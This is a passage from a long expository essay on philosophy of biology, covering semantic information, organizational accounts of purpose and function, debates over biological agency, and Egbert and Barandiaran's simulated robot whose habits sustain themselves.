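Origin-of-life researchers study protocells, simple cell-like systems that may resemble the forerunners of living cells. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, in *Behavioral metabolution*, used their model to ask how metabolism-based behaviour might have affected early evolution. In one scenario, a compound new to a simulated protocell activates a new metabolic pathway, and the protocell becomes attracted to the compound without any change to its motors or sensors.

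They describe this as an intrinsic evaluation of a new situation, made in the moment. It is the clearest case in this literature of a standard that does not depend on natural selection, because no ancestor of the protocell ever encountered the compound. But the protocell evaluates the compound only by its effect on the one substance that controls tumbling. A compound that increased this substance while slowly dissolving the membrane would attract the protocell and kill it.

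Chemists can also make droplets that move by themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues mention a 2007 experiment by Martin Hanczyc and colleagues, who put a reactive chemical into droplets of oil and placed them in water. The chemical reacts at a droplet's surface and sets up a flow inside the droplet. This flow pushes the droplet along and carries fresh chemical to the surface, which helps sustain the reaction. The droplet moves more like a bacterium than a flame does, but it makes neither its oil nor its fuel, and when the fuel runs out it remains as a drop of oil. Its existence therefore depends less on its own activity than a flame's or a bacterium's does.

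### How much survival depends on information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure of meaning that applied to any physical system and didn't require an outside goal. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to maintain its own existence. They measure it by comparing what happens to the system with what would have happened if its correlations with the environment were scrambled.

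In one of their examples, we move rocks at random from one field to another. The rocks are no more likely to have crumbled to dust after a year, so whatever information a rock carries about its field does almost nothing to keep it intact. Hurricanes are similar over an hour, as long as we move them to other places with warm water and cool air. But if we move birds that have stored food to random forests, their memories no longer match where food is hidden, and more of them die.

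Suppose each bird has hidden its food in one of two trees and remembers which one. It also remembers whether a nearby stone was grey or white. The two facts are independent, and each has two equally likely possibilities, so the bird's memory carries 2 bits of information about the forest. Birds that go to the right tree survive the year, and the rest starve.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's viability by how low the entropy of its state is. They use low entropy because a system that is equally likely to be in very many states is unlikely to be in one of the few that count as existing. In a simplified example, suppose a living bird has one possible state and a dead bird has eight equally likely states of decay. If every bird survives, the entropy is 0 bits. If half survive, it is ½ × 1 + 8 × (1/16) × 4 = 2.5 bits.

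| What we leave intact | Information left | Birds that survive | Entropy after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and stone | 2 bits | All | 0 bits |
| Tree only | 1 bit | All | 0 bits |
| Stone only | 1 bit | Half | 2.5 bits |
| Neither | 0 bits | Half | 2.5 bits |

The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of information we can leave intact without any loss of viability, which is 1 bit here. The other bit is meaningless in this sense. The value of the information is the viability the birds lose when we scramble all of it, which is 2.5 bits. The value can be negative, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example of a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. The bacterium would do better if we scrambled what it senses.

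*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the measure to a simulated forager. The researchers knew of only one earlier application, a short study of synthetic cells. Their forager moves at constant speed, burns fuel at a fixed rate, and turns towards any food within range of its sensor. It dies when its fuel runs out, and its viability is its expected lifetime. The researchers added noise to the sensor, so that the forager set off in a random direction within some angle of the food. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 levels of noise.

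The noise made almost no difference to how long the forager lived until it passed a critical level, when the forager's expected lifetime dropped sharply. This is partly because the forager collects any food it passes closely enough. If the food is 10 units away and the forager can collect it from 1 unit away, any heading within about 6 degrees of the right one will do. A heading that precise carries about 5 bits of information, and further precision would not help the forager survive. Sowinski and colleagues report similar results for other ways of searching and other measures of viability.

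Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of semantic information makes precise the claim that some conditions help a system to continue and others hinder it. It allows for degrees, and it can show that a system's use of information is harming it. But the researcher must still make several choices, including where to draw the line between system and environment, what timescale to use, and how to measure viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss making some of these choices by finding the options that yield the most semantic information, which might also identify agents automatically. Their own measure of viability rates a frozen bacterium highly because its state hardly changes.

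A more basic difficulty is that the survival of things without norms can also depend on information. Suppose children on many beaches build sandcastles just above the local high-tide line. The position of each castle correlates with the tides on its beach, and if we moved the castles to random beaches, the sea would destroy many of them. By this measure, the correlation is valuable to the castles, although they do nothing with it.

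Kolchinsky and Wolpert answer this case by distinguishing information that a system has stored from information that it acquires as it interacts with its environment. A sandcastle acquires none, but a pressure cooker does, because its valve responds when the stove raises the pressure, and the cooker might burst if the valve opened at random. The measure therefore captures how a system's persistence depends on information, but not a standard by which the system succeeds or fails. That isn't a flaw, since Kolchinsky and Wolpert designed the measure to cover rocks and hurricanes as well as organisms, but calling the information "meaningful" for the system goes beyond what they calculate.

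Sowinski and colleagues' forager shows that a system can depend on something to survive without that dependence setting a norm for it. The forager needs information about food to survive, and it uses that information well. Yet it turns towards food in the same way whether its tank is full or nearly empty. As with Adler's bacterium, nothing in its behaviour depends on how close it is to death.

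## Whether self-maintenance gives a system real purposes

A norm only sets a standard for an activity, whereas a purpose also helps explain why the activity happens. Biologists say that a heart beats in order to circulate blood and that a bacterium swims in order to feed, which seems to explain each activity by something that happens later. Later events cannot cause earlier ones, so philosophers have long suspected that teleology, or explanation by purposes, is only a manner of speaking when applied to living things without minds. Many enactivists and autonomy theorists think self-maintenance makes such explanations literally true.

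### Kant's natural purposes

The modern debate goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant calls an organism a natural purpose, meaning that it is "cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree, which produces other trees of its kind, builds its own wood as it grows, and has leaves and branches that keep one another alive.

Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, finds two conditions in Kant's account. The parts of anything purposive exist and have their form because of their relation to the whole. A watch meets this condition because the watchmaker shaped each gear to fit an idea of the finished watch. The parts of a natural purpose must also produce and shape one another, and so make up the whole on which they depend. A watch does not meet this second condition because its gears do not produce one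 another.

Kant thought that judging an organism to have a purpose can guide our investigation of it but does not establish what it really is. In his view, mechanical laws explain wholes by their parts and do not allow for a whole that determines its parts. *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency* (Moss, 2024) illustrates his position with objects on a desk. When one falls off, we apply a law we already have, the law of gravity. If one took off by itself and headed for the window, no familiar law would fit, and we might judge that it was acting for a purpose of its own. Kant calls a judgment that we make for lack of a law "reflective".

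Kant therefore gives investigators two maxims. They should judge all material things to be possible by mechanical laws alone, but also accept that they cannot judge some things this way. The two would contradict each other as claims about nature, but a scientist can follow both. As Moss reads him, Kant advises biologists to take an organism's purposive organization as given and then pursue mechanical explanation as far as they can. An anatomist who assumes that every organ has a purpose has a reason to study the spleen and may well learn what it does, although this wouldn't prove the assumption.

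### From a way of judging to a fact about nature

Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela argued in 2002 that biology no longer needed Kant's caution about attributing purposes to organisms. Kant had no theory of how matter could organize itself, whereas the theory of autopoiesis describes how a cell does so. Drawing also on Jonas, they concluded that an organism really has purposes, because it has to maintain its own identity and values what it encounters accordingly. Varela had previously taken the opposite position with Maturana.

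In 2016, the philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected to this argument's reliance on Jonas. Jonas starts from our own experience of caring whether we live and extends it to all organisms. Villalobos and Ward regard this as anthropomorphism, which would put enactivism at odds with the science it hopes to reform. They recommend returning to Maturana's theory, which explains living things without appealing to purposes. This is a serious objection to Weber and Varela, since self-production alone does not seem to supply the concern Jonas describes.

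Mossio and Bich defend real purposes with an argument that does not mention experience. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Something has a purpose if one of its effects helps to explain why it exists.
2. Most things do not meet this condition. A stone's splash does not explain the stone. A knife's cutting does help to explain the knife, but only because a maker wanted something that cuts.
3. In an organism, the explanation needs no maker. A heart's beating sends blood to the lungs for oxygen and then through the heart's own arteries, so its beating in this minute helps to explain why there is still a working heart in the next.
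4. This is more than a cycle such as the water cycle, because the organism's activity produces the very constraints that make the circular process possible. Mossio and Bich call this self-constraint.
5. The organism therefore helps to determine the conditions of its own existence. Those conditions are its goal, and the goal is intrinsic because the organism's own activity sets it.

Cuciniello quotes Mossio and Bich's conclusion that, for biological systems, "their goal and their own existence are one and the same thing".

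This argument does not require anything to act backwards in time. Steps 2 to 4 are causal claims that a strict mechanist could accept, so the conclusion depends mainly on step 1. Anyone who thinks a purpose requires a mind to represent it will reject that step.

Step 1 is also too broad by itself. In a well-known counterexample, a stick drifting down a stream lodges against a rock, and the backwash it creates holds it there. The stick's position has an effect that explains why it stays there, but nobody thinks it is there to make backwash. Step 4 excludes this case because the stick produces neither itself nor the rock. Mossio and Bich's argument is therefore only as strong as the distinction between self-constraint and other loops, which is clear for sticks but less clear for rivers and flames.

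### Whether a whole can cause itself

The philosopher Thomas Teufel doubts that anything in nature could be both the cause and the effect of itself. Cuciniello considers this an important objection that organizational theorists had not yet answered.

Teufel concludes that intrinsically purposive things in nature are "a myth". Suppose an organism replaces some of its cells between noon and one o'clock. The organism at noon affects the cells, and the new cells help to make up the organism at one. If a whole is simply the sum of its parts, these are two different wholes, because their parts differ, and one has caused the other, which is ordinary mechanism. If they are strictly the same whole, it has caused itself, which mechanism does not allow. We could identify the whole by something other than its parts, but then we would have given up explaining organisms by how parts and wholes depend on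 each other.

Cuciniello answers that the relations between the constraints stay the same. The body replaces the molecules in the heart and lungs, but the two organs continue to depend on each other. These relations hold between parts, so the whole is not something in addition to them. The theorists also describe the network without specifying which constraint acts first, because the heart and lungs influence each other continuously and over several timescales.

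This explains how an organism can remain the same thing while its material changes, but it is less clear that it makes anything its own cause. Each heartbeat uses oxygen that earlier heartbeats supplied, and this order exists in the body even if a description leaves it out. Mossio and Bich don't need strict self-causation, though, because their first step requires only that the effects of past beating explain why the heart still exists. Teufel could accept this and reply that it is still just mechanism. The two sides would then agree about what happens in the body but disagree about whether to call it purpose.

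### What a heart is for

Purposes also come up when biologists ask what an organ is for. According to The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions*, two accounts have dominated philosophical discussion since the 1980s. The causal-role account defines a part's function as whatever it contributes to a complex system, which makes it hard to distinguish what a heart does from what it ought to do. The selected-effects account defines function as the effect for which natural selection favoured the part.

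In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) propose that a part has a function if it helps maintain a closed organization that in turn maintains the part. They argue that this explains why the part exists and identifies, without arbitrary choices, the norms it should meet. The selected-effects account also does both, but it relies on the history of a population rather than the organism's present organization.

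| Case | Selected-effects account | Organizational account |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy heart | Its function is to pump, because pumping helped ancestors with hearts to survive and reproduce | Its function is to pump, because pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart |
| The sound of the heartbeat | No function | No function |
| A new enzyme that lets a mutant bacterium digest a sugar its ancestors could not use | No function yet | Has a function as soon as it helps to maintain the cell |
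| A heart too weak for the body's needs | Malfunctions, because it does not do what selection favoured hearts for doing | Malfunctions, because it does not do what the other organs need it to do |
| An ovary | Its function is to produce eggs | Has a function only if the organization extends to the next generation |

The accounts agree about the healthy heart but explain different things, and both explanations can be true. The history of selection explains why animals have hearts, while the body's organization explains why a particular heart is still working.

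The two accounts conflict over the new enzyme. A defender of selected effects has to say that the enzyme benefits the first mutant by luck and acquires a function only after selection has favoured it, though it would be hard to say in which generation. The organizational account, on which the enzyme already has a function in the first mutant, is more natural here. It also doesn't count every lucky benefit as a function. A splinter that happened to plug a wound would help maintain the body, but it would have no function because the body would do nothing to maintain it.

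Cuciniello discusses a goat born with two legs that manages to live. If the norm for goats comes from their evolutionary history, this goat is defective. If the norm is viability, it is on a par with a four-legged goat. Both judgments seem reasonable, because the goat's development went wrong by the standard of its ancestors, but it may still have everything its own way of living requires.

Malfunction is harder for the organizational account to explain. If a part's function is what it contributes, then a part that contributes nothing seems to have no function to fail at. Saborido and Moreno (2015) try to explain malfunction using the idea of adaptive regulation in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*. Cuciniello explains a related idea, that each part of an organism presupposes certain activity from the others. An adult's heart pumps about 5 litres of blood a minute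 at rest, and the brain and kidneys depend on roughly that supply. A heart that pumps only 3 litres still contributes, so it still has a function, but it contributes less than the other organs presuppose. Regulation can sometimes make up for such a shortfall, as when a person loses a kidney and the remaining one grows.

This works well for a weak heart. It is less convincing for a kidney that has stopped working in a patient who lives on dialysis. That kidney contributes nothing, and the machine meets the other organs' needs, so it is unclear why the kidney ought to be filtering blood. Answering that kidneys are for filtering blood appeals to kidneys in general and perhaps to their history. Corti, quoted by Cuciniello, raises a similar problem about regulation. If a regulatory system sets the standard for other parts, we still need to know what sets the standard for the regulatory system.

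Ovaries pose a different difficulty, because a woman can live without them. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) respond that the organization a trait maintains can continue across generations. An ovary then has a function because it contributes to that longer-lasting organization. But the function now depends on a line of descent, which brings the organizational account closer to the rival it was meant to replace.

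### Tadpoles and frogs

Cuciniello's main criticism is that Mossio and Bich's argument succeeds only for a narrow range of purposes. It suits an organism that keeps its organization much as it is, but a tadpole dismantles its gills and tail to become a frog. That change defeats the tadpole's goal if the goal is to preserve its present organization, but may serve it if the goal is simply to exist. Cuciniello points out that organizational theorists have used both definitions of the goal, and that the difference matters only when the organization changes.

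Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, accepts that closure of constraints was too narrow a basis for purpose and replaces it with regulatory control, the capacity of living systems to maintain themselves by controlling their own internal processes and behaviour. In related work that Cuciniello discusses, Bich and Derek Skillings apply this approach to development. They argue that an animal has a self-maintaining organization at every stage, so a tadpole is not an intermediate stage on the way to a frog. In their account, development is the regulated replacement of one such organization by another.

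This avoids treating an animal's youth as a mere means to its adulthood. But another philosopher, Tiago Rama, objects that a tadpole's present needs do not explain why it becomes a frog, since the tadpole is already maintaining itself.

Laura Nuño de la Rosa argues that some early embryos do not maintain themselves as wholes. The first divisions of the fertilized egg depend mainly on what happens within individual cells, which only later form an integrated organism. Bich and Skillings reply that development begins when the cells have formed one organism, not with the egg. Embryologists can investigate how far the early cells depend on one another, but this reply depends on choosing not to call what those cells do "development".

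Cuciniello also asks where the goals of regulation come from. If natural selection shaped the systems that turn tadpoles into frogs, then perhaps regulation merely "establishes goals on behalf of natural selection". The organism would pursue goals it had no part in setting, and the organizational account would explain purpose by natural selection, as its rival does. Cuciniello tentatively suggests counting the whole evolving lineage as the organized system, since organisms influence how their own lineage evolves.

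The suggestion may not be necessary, because where a goal came from does not settle whose goal it is. A woman's love of music may be her own even though her parents gave it to her. But someone could argue in the same way that a thermostat's target temperature is its own, even though an engineer chose it. Unlike a thermostat, though, an organism depends on its own regulation to stay in existence. If this dependence makes a goal intrinsic, a goal can be intrinsic even if it came from evolution.

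### Is there a research programme?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, question whether biologists need the concept of agency. They criticize the view that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no evidence that this view could advance experimental research. They think feedback mechanisms that operate at many scales and evolved by natural selection better explain the same phenomena.

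Cuciniello reports DiFrisco and Gawne's argument that specific parts of an organism, such as genes or neurons, always do the controlling, even when the whole organism may seem to control a daily rhythm or an escape from a predator. Organizational theorists need not disagree, because by "the whole" they mean the parts and their relations. DiFrisco and Gawne allow that this view may be a "defensible form of holism".

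They also argue that a goal explains a system's behaviour only if we can link the goal to some detectable feature of the system other than the outcome of that behaviour. If our only evidence that a cell aims at food is that it reaches food, the aim does not explain how it got there. They doubt that anyone can identify such a feature without referring to natural selection.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that agency is a phenomenon to explain, not an alternative to mechanistic explanation. Photosynthesis consists of light absorption and electron movement, but biologists still consider it real. Natural selection does not make the study of agency redundant either. Knowing that hunger is an adaptation does not tell us how a body produces it or what an animal does about it. Similarly, evolution explains why hares flee from foxes, but which way a particular hare turns depends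 on its tiredness, the ground and the fox's distance. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how organisms combine such factors and resolve conflicts between their goals. Such a theory might also help identify what a robot or an AI system would need to be an agent.

Ball is right that mechanisms, natural selection and agency need not compete. But calling agency a phenomenon does not establish which systems have it, and one of his own examples shows how easy it is to misidentify it. To illustrate how readily people see purposes in moving shapes, DiFrisco and Gawne describe an animation in which a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, seems to chase a bacterium. Ball answers that the phage's pursuit is as goal-directed as a fox's, and attributes it to feedback between sensing and movement. But phages cannot propel themselves and generally reach bacteria by drifting into them. Looking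 for a detectable feature besides the outcome, as DiFrisco and Gawne recommend, would have exposed the mistake.

Barandiaran and colleagues' definition supplies such a feature: whether the way a system regulates its coupling with its environment depends on its own viability. A partial test is to block a bacterium's metabolism and see whether it still swims towards food, which requires no knowledge of the bacterium's ancestors. So agency is at least open to experiment. But a biologist interested only in metabolism might do the same experiment, which gives DiFrisco and Gawne some reason to say that the concept of agency adds little to it.

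Some of the disagreement comes from the word "agent" itself. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose classification Moss reviews, distinguishes four concepts:

- **Minimal agent.** It does things, and does not merely have things happen to it.
- **Intelligent agent.** It senses its environment and responds flexibly, as in definitions from artificial intelligence.
- **Rational agent.** Its choices are consistent enough that it behaves as if it were maximizing some quantity, as in economics.
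- **Intentional agent.** It acts on beliefs, desires and intentions.

Okasha also separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the practice of treating them as if they were to understand how their behaviour evolved. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept the practice while rejecting the claim. Okasha thinks the concept of an intelligent agent comes closest to what people who make the claim mean, but that none of the four concepts captures the autonomy that seems to set organisms apart.

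Moss replies that Okasha assumes from the start that agency is special to organisms. If we accept only definitions that single out organisms, we cannot ask whether anything else in nature is an agent, or whether a machine could be. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it requires a certain kind of organization and leaves open which things have it.

### How a system is made and how it responds

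People who agree that organisms have purposes still disagree about what those purposes depend on. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda contrasts two approaches. On constitutive accounts, which include Barandiaran and colleagues' and most of the organizational work, agency depends on how a system is made. On dynamical accounts, such as the philosopher Denis Walsh's, it depends on how the system responds to its circumstances.

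Walsh's account, as Fulda presents it, defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another. A goal is a state that a system tends to reach and keep under many different conditions. The system's repertoire is the range of responses it could make, and its affordances are the features of its situation that help or hinder it in reaching the goal. When a cheetah chases a gazelle and the gazelle turns left, that turn is an affordance, and the cheetah draws on its repertoire to turn left too. It would have turned right if the gazelle had. An amoeba that hunts smaller microbes shows much the same pattern, although it has no legs or brain.

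Patterns of this kind allow a purpose to explain a response without causing it. Suppose an animal does A in order to reach a goal. Fulda takes this to imply two conditional statements:

- If the goal had required B instead of A, the animal would have done B.
- If the animal had had a different goal, it would have done whatever that goal required.

An account of the nerves and muscles explains how the cheetah turned left. We can tell that the turn was no accident because the cheetah would have moved differently if the chase had required it.

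Fulda argues that constitutive accounts miss this. We cannot infer what an organism would have done in other circumstances from the causal fact that an activity is necessary for its survival. He adds that organisms often fail at their goals without dying, as when an animal fails to catch an insect or to cool itself slightly, so their goals cannot simply be the conditions of their existence. These are fair objections to the argument that identifies an organism's goal with its existence. They are less damaging to Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity, which already covers what a system would do in other circumstances and allows it to fail without dying.

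Dynamical accounts have the opposite weakness, because they leave out what inside the organism produces the pattern. Fulda therefore proposes that biologists use both approaches, first identifying agents by how they respond and then investigating the organization that makes those responses possible. He compares agency with viscosity, which physicists define by resistance to flow and not by any particular molecules. Honey, water and milk are all viscous, although they consist of different molecules. Gold, by contrast, is defined by its atomic structure.

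This division is sensible, but the comparison with viscosity creates a difficulty. A guided missile also turns when its target turns, and would have turned the other way if the target had. Fulda accepts that missiles and thermostats are goal-directed but denies that they are agents, because their goals come from a designer. Yet we cannot tell from the pattern of their responses where their goals came from. To distinguish a missile from a cheetah, we have to know how each is organized or how it came to exist. Organization or history must therefore help to define agency, whereas Fulda wants organization only to explain how agency works.

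One advantage of the conditionals is that biologists can test them. Fulda says that a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient would typically have moved differently if its goal or its affordances had been different. Adler's results suggest that this is sometimes false of *E. coli*, whereas *Azospirillum brasilense* fits it better. So whether a bacterium swims in order to feed, in Walsh's sense, is partly a question of fact, and the answer can vary with the species and the chemical. Experiments can also determine how far the cells of an early embryo depend on one another, and which parts of an animal control its escape from a predator.

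Other disagreements would remain after any experiment. Teufel could agree with Mossio and Bich about every cause and effect in a living body and still disagree with them about whether its self-maintenance amounts to a purpose. The two accounts of function both rely on real facts about hearts, and which facts a biologist should cite depends on whether she wants to know why animals have hearts or what keeps a particular heart going. Evidence could partly settle DiFrisco and Gawne's dispute with Ball over whether "agency" is a useful way to group mechanisms as different as a cheetah's brain and a bacterium's metabolism. Biologists will be able to judge that better once someone has tried to build a general theory of agency and test it.

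## Motives that do not serve survival

A Pacific salmon stops eating when it returns from the sea to its home river, where it swims upstream, spawns and dies. Spawning works against the salmon's own continued existence, which is its goal according to Mossio and Bich. Much human behaviour also conflicts with that goal. Parents die for their children, protesters go on hunger strike, and climbers risk their lives to reach a summit. Even a kitten at play uses energy and gets no food in return.

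An account that derives every norm from survival can treat actions that harm the organism as failures. A bacterium that swims into poison, for example, has made a mistake by its own standard. But a salmon that dies after spawning has not made a mistake, and a climber who risks death and reaches the summit has succeeded. The account has to count both as errors or find another source for the standard they meet.

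Autonomy theorists can argue that such behaviour does help to maintain a self-maintaining system, though perhaps one larger than the individual animal. Or they can accept that some purposes do not depend on the organism's survival, and explain where those purposes come from.

### Widening the system to include offspring

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno proposed, in discussing ovaries, that an organization can continue from one generation to the next. Their proposal also applies to the salmon. Spawning maintains an organization that includes her offspring, and her death ends only one stage of it. A parent who dies rescuing a child likewise preserves part of an organization that includes them both.

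However, a line of descent is a different kind of system from a body. In a body, the heart and lungs keep each other going. A salmon's ovaries help to produce her daughter, but nothing in the daughter maintains the mother's ovaries. The individuals form a chain, and we can describe it as a loop only by referring to kinds instead of individuals, as when we say that ovaries produce salmon and salmon produce ovaries.

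Bodies also contain chains, as defenders could point out, since today's enzymes help make tomorrow's and then break down. But the parts of a body also exist together and adjust to one another. A salmon dies before her eggs hatch, so how her offspring fare cannot change what she does. Nothing in the lineage detects that it is dying out and acts to prevent this, so the lineage lacks the adaptivity that Di Paolo requires for norms.

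Widening the system also fails to explain fasting, climbing and play, which need not produce offspring. Play may train a kitten in skills it will need for hunting, and climbing may keep a person fit. But if any benefit is enough, however remote, no behaviour could count against the view. Even a real benefit may not be the motive, since the kitten presumably isn't playing to become a better hunter.

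### Self-sacrifice in colonies and bodies

Colonies of social insects fit the wider view better than lineages do. In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, Stapleton and Froese (2015) apply the three conditions of the 2009 definition to several kinds of group. They point out that a colony's food supply and internal temperature result from its members' behaviour and in turn change that behaviour in ways that keep the colony viable. Chemical markers distinguish members from outsiders, and specialized guards keep intruders out. When a worker dies defending the colony, the colony's norms have overridden her own.

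A flock of birds is a weaker candidate for agency. Programmers can simulate flocking with three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' velocity, and stay near the centre of the group. Stapleton and Froese think a flock may be an individual and probably meets the asymmetry condition, but they can't see how it could have norms. The flock exists only as long as the birds follow the rules, so it has no way to detect that it is close to breaking up and do something about it.

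The cells of an animal's body raise the opposite problem, because the body controls them so tightly that it can even make a cell destroy itself, a process called apoptosis. Stapleton and Froese ask whether the body takes over the cell's agency. They tentatively suggest that the cell still acts, with the body as an unusually restrictive environment, and they treat agency as a matter of degree.

This explains why a worker's death can be a success for her colony, but not why it would be a success for her. This omission may not matter for ants, which perhaps have few purposes apart from the colony's, but it does for the hunger striker, who sees the fast as her own act and may be defying every group she belongs to.

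### Habits that need to be kept up

The most developed version of the other answer applies the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour. Barandiaran has argued since 2007 that habits can form a self-sustaining organization distinct from metabolism. He developed the idea with Di Paolo and Thomas Buhrmann in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) calls this sensorimotor autonomy and defines it as an agent's capacity "to sustain and regulate the structures that generate behavior".

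The basic unit is a habit, in a broad sense that includes skills. A habit coordinates a nervous system, a body and some regular features of the surroundings. It fades without use, but performing it strengthens whatever supports it, such as the connections between neurons.

On Barandiaran's view, a network of habits can persist or fall apart much as a body can, and it has needs of its own. A pianist, for example, needs to practise to remain a pianist, whether or not practising helps her stay alive. Her finger technique gets worse without practice and recovers with it. Being able to read music makes new pieces easier to learn, and playing with friends gives her a reason to practise. If she injures a hand, she may lose this whole way of life although her survival is not at risk.

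This answer to the survival objection is attractive because it explains how someone can have a lot at stake in an activity that does nothing for her body. It also suggests that a machine might have norms without a metabolism. In a passage that Egbert and Barandiaran quote, Di Paolo proposes to endow robots "not with *life*, but with the mechanisms for acquiring a *way of life*".

### A simulated robot with habits

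Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a simulation to show how a habit could sustain itself. They compare a habit to a path across a field. Walking wears down the grass, and people prefer to walk where the grass is worn, so a path that people use tends to stay in use.

In the simulation, the robot's past movements take the place of the worn grass. The robot's sensorimotor state consists of its sensor readings and motor settings at a given moment. As the robot moves, its controller stores traces, called nodes in the paper. Each trace records a state, how that state was changing, and a weight. When the robot returns close to a recorded state, the trace makes the motors change as they did before. It also draws the robot towards the recorded state, which helps correct small deviations.

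A new trace has a weight *w* of 0. The weight then changes at the rate

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where *d* is 1 when the robot is exactly in the recorded state and drops quickly towards 0 as it moves away. The weight determines how much influence the trace has:

influence = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0025w))

A trace's influence starts at 1 and always lies between 0 and 2. If we assume the robot is always either exactly in the recorded state or far from it, the trace keeps its influence as long as the robot spends a tenth of its time in that state.

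| Share of time in the recorded state | Influence after 400 time units | Influence after 1,000 time units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| One tenth | 1 | 1 |
| One fifth | 1.46 | 1.85 |

The controller averages the nearby traces, so a weak trace loses control only where stronger or newer ones compete with it.

In the simplest experiment, a robot with one motor and one light sensor moved along a line. Egbert and Barandiaran drove it back and forth on one side of a light for 20 time units, then let the traces control it. The robot kept moving back and forth in much the same way. When the researchers put it somewhere else, it soon resumed this movement.

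They then trained a robot with two wheels and two light sensors to approach a light directly, approach it while weaving from side to side, or avoid it. Each behaviour, including the weaving, continued after training for longer than the original traces would have stayed effective without reinforcement, so the behaviour was maintaining the traces that produced it.

In a third experiment, the researchers gave an untrained robot 5,000 traces generated by random walks and watched what it did from different starting points. It settled into repeated movements, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In one group, the robot circled the light in a square path with rounded corners. Other robots, with different random traces, developed habits that kept them away from the light. Some habits also caused themselves to stop. One robot turned in a tight loop that took it slightly closer to the light each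 time, until it reached states where other traces determined its movement.

Nobody gave this robot a task or a reward, so its habits came from the random traces, its body and its surroundings. In the 2022 paper, the kind of sensor also mattered. Habits formed in robots with vision resembled one another more than they resembled those formed in robots with hearing.

A habit can also affect which other habits develop. A robot that always avoids light, for example, cannot form habits that need bright light. Egbert and Barandiaran expect that some habits help each other persist, as the pianist's do, but the 2014 experiments do not test this.

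This model is easier for other researchers to check than the 1974 simulation of autopoiesis was. Egbert and Barandiaran (2015) corrected a misprinted formula in a *Corrigendum*. Gillard, Fix and Dutech (2022) published a replication study, *[Re] Modeling habits as self-sustained patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, and its code.

### Which conditions a habit meets

A robot with this kind of controller produced the self-maintaining patterns that Egbert regards as adaptive individuals. If he is right, these patterns meet the individuality condition and part of the normativity condition. He also compares their adaptation with the metabolism-independent and metabolism-based forms of bacterial chemotaxis. The comparison matters because a habit would have to respond to its own decline to have norms in Di Paolo's sense.

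The habits in the 2014 model do not seem to do this. The pull towards familiar states helps a habit survive a disturbance, but it is no stronger when the habit is close to disappearing. In Di Paolo's terms, such a habit is robust but not adaptive. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that they had not yet explored how far habits can be adaptive.

The asymmetry condition is also difficult to apply to a habit. Egbert and Barandiaran stress that a habit includes both the traces in the controller and the repeated interaction between the robot and its surroundings. But the asymmetry condition requires us to distinguish the agent's contribution to this interaction from the environment's.

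A network of habits in one body is a better candidate for agency than a single habit. If a pianist notices that her playing is getting worse and practises more, one habit is correcting the decline of another. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether agency needs a self-regulating network or a single habit is enough.

Even a network does not account for all of the pianist's standards. Playing the same wrong note every day keeps her habit going and makes the mistake more likely, but she still considers it a mistake. The need to keep up a habit can explain why she practises, but not why she tries to play well. That may depend on other parts of her life, such as her teacher's corrections or her love of the piece.

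### Whose norm is an addiction?

If habits have their own norms, those norms can conflict with the body's. Egbert and Barandiaran describe experiments in which rats learned routes to water. Rats that were short of salt kept taking the familiar route, although another led to the saltier water they needed.

Addiction is a more serious case. A smoker has cigarettes with her morning coffee and on her breaks at work, and each one makes the next more likely, so the habit sustains itself while it damages her lungs. Each cigarette is a failure by the body's norm, but the habit persists only if she keeps smoking.

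We could say that the body's norm takes priority, because no habit can outlast the body that performs it. Smoking would then be an error, which is sensible, but so would climbing and hunger strikes, which was the original objection.

We could also say that the norm belongs to the smoking habit rather than the smoker, since someone trying to quit may well feel that the craving acts against her. But the pianist's practice is also a self-sustaining habit, and we don't want to conclude that the habit, rather than the pianist, does the practising.

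It is better to ask how the habit affects the rest of the network. A gambler can lose her friends, her job and her other interests even if her body stays healthy. Piano practice usually leaves room for other activities and supports some of them. This difference is factual, and it explains why an addiction can be bad for someone by her own standards.

This answer fails if the addiction holds the network together. Suppose a man's friendships, evenings and daily routine revolve around drinking. Stopping would threaten his present way of life more than continuing would, so the account seems to imply that he ought to go on drinking. Defenders could say that he should preserve his capacity to have some way of life, not the one he has now. Cuciniello raised the same choice about the tadpole, whose goal could be to preserve its present organization or simply to exist.

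The drinker may also want to stop. That wish could be part of his network of habits too, perhaps because he has promised his children to stop. We would then need to know why the wish represents him better than the drinking does. Comparing their strength cannot tell us, because the drinking may be much stronger. Sensorimotor autonomy explains how a person can have several sets of norms, but not yet which of them are the person's own.

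### Groups and people with devices

If we attribute norms to habits, we may have to attribute them to too many other things. Egbert and Barandiaran give the example of a path across a field, which persists because people walk on it and grows over when they stop. Nobody thinks the path has failed when it grows over, so self-reinforcement is not enough for a norm. Requiring adaptivity would exclude the path, but it would also exclude the simulated habits.

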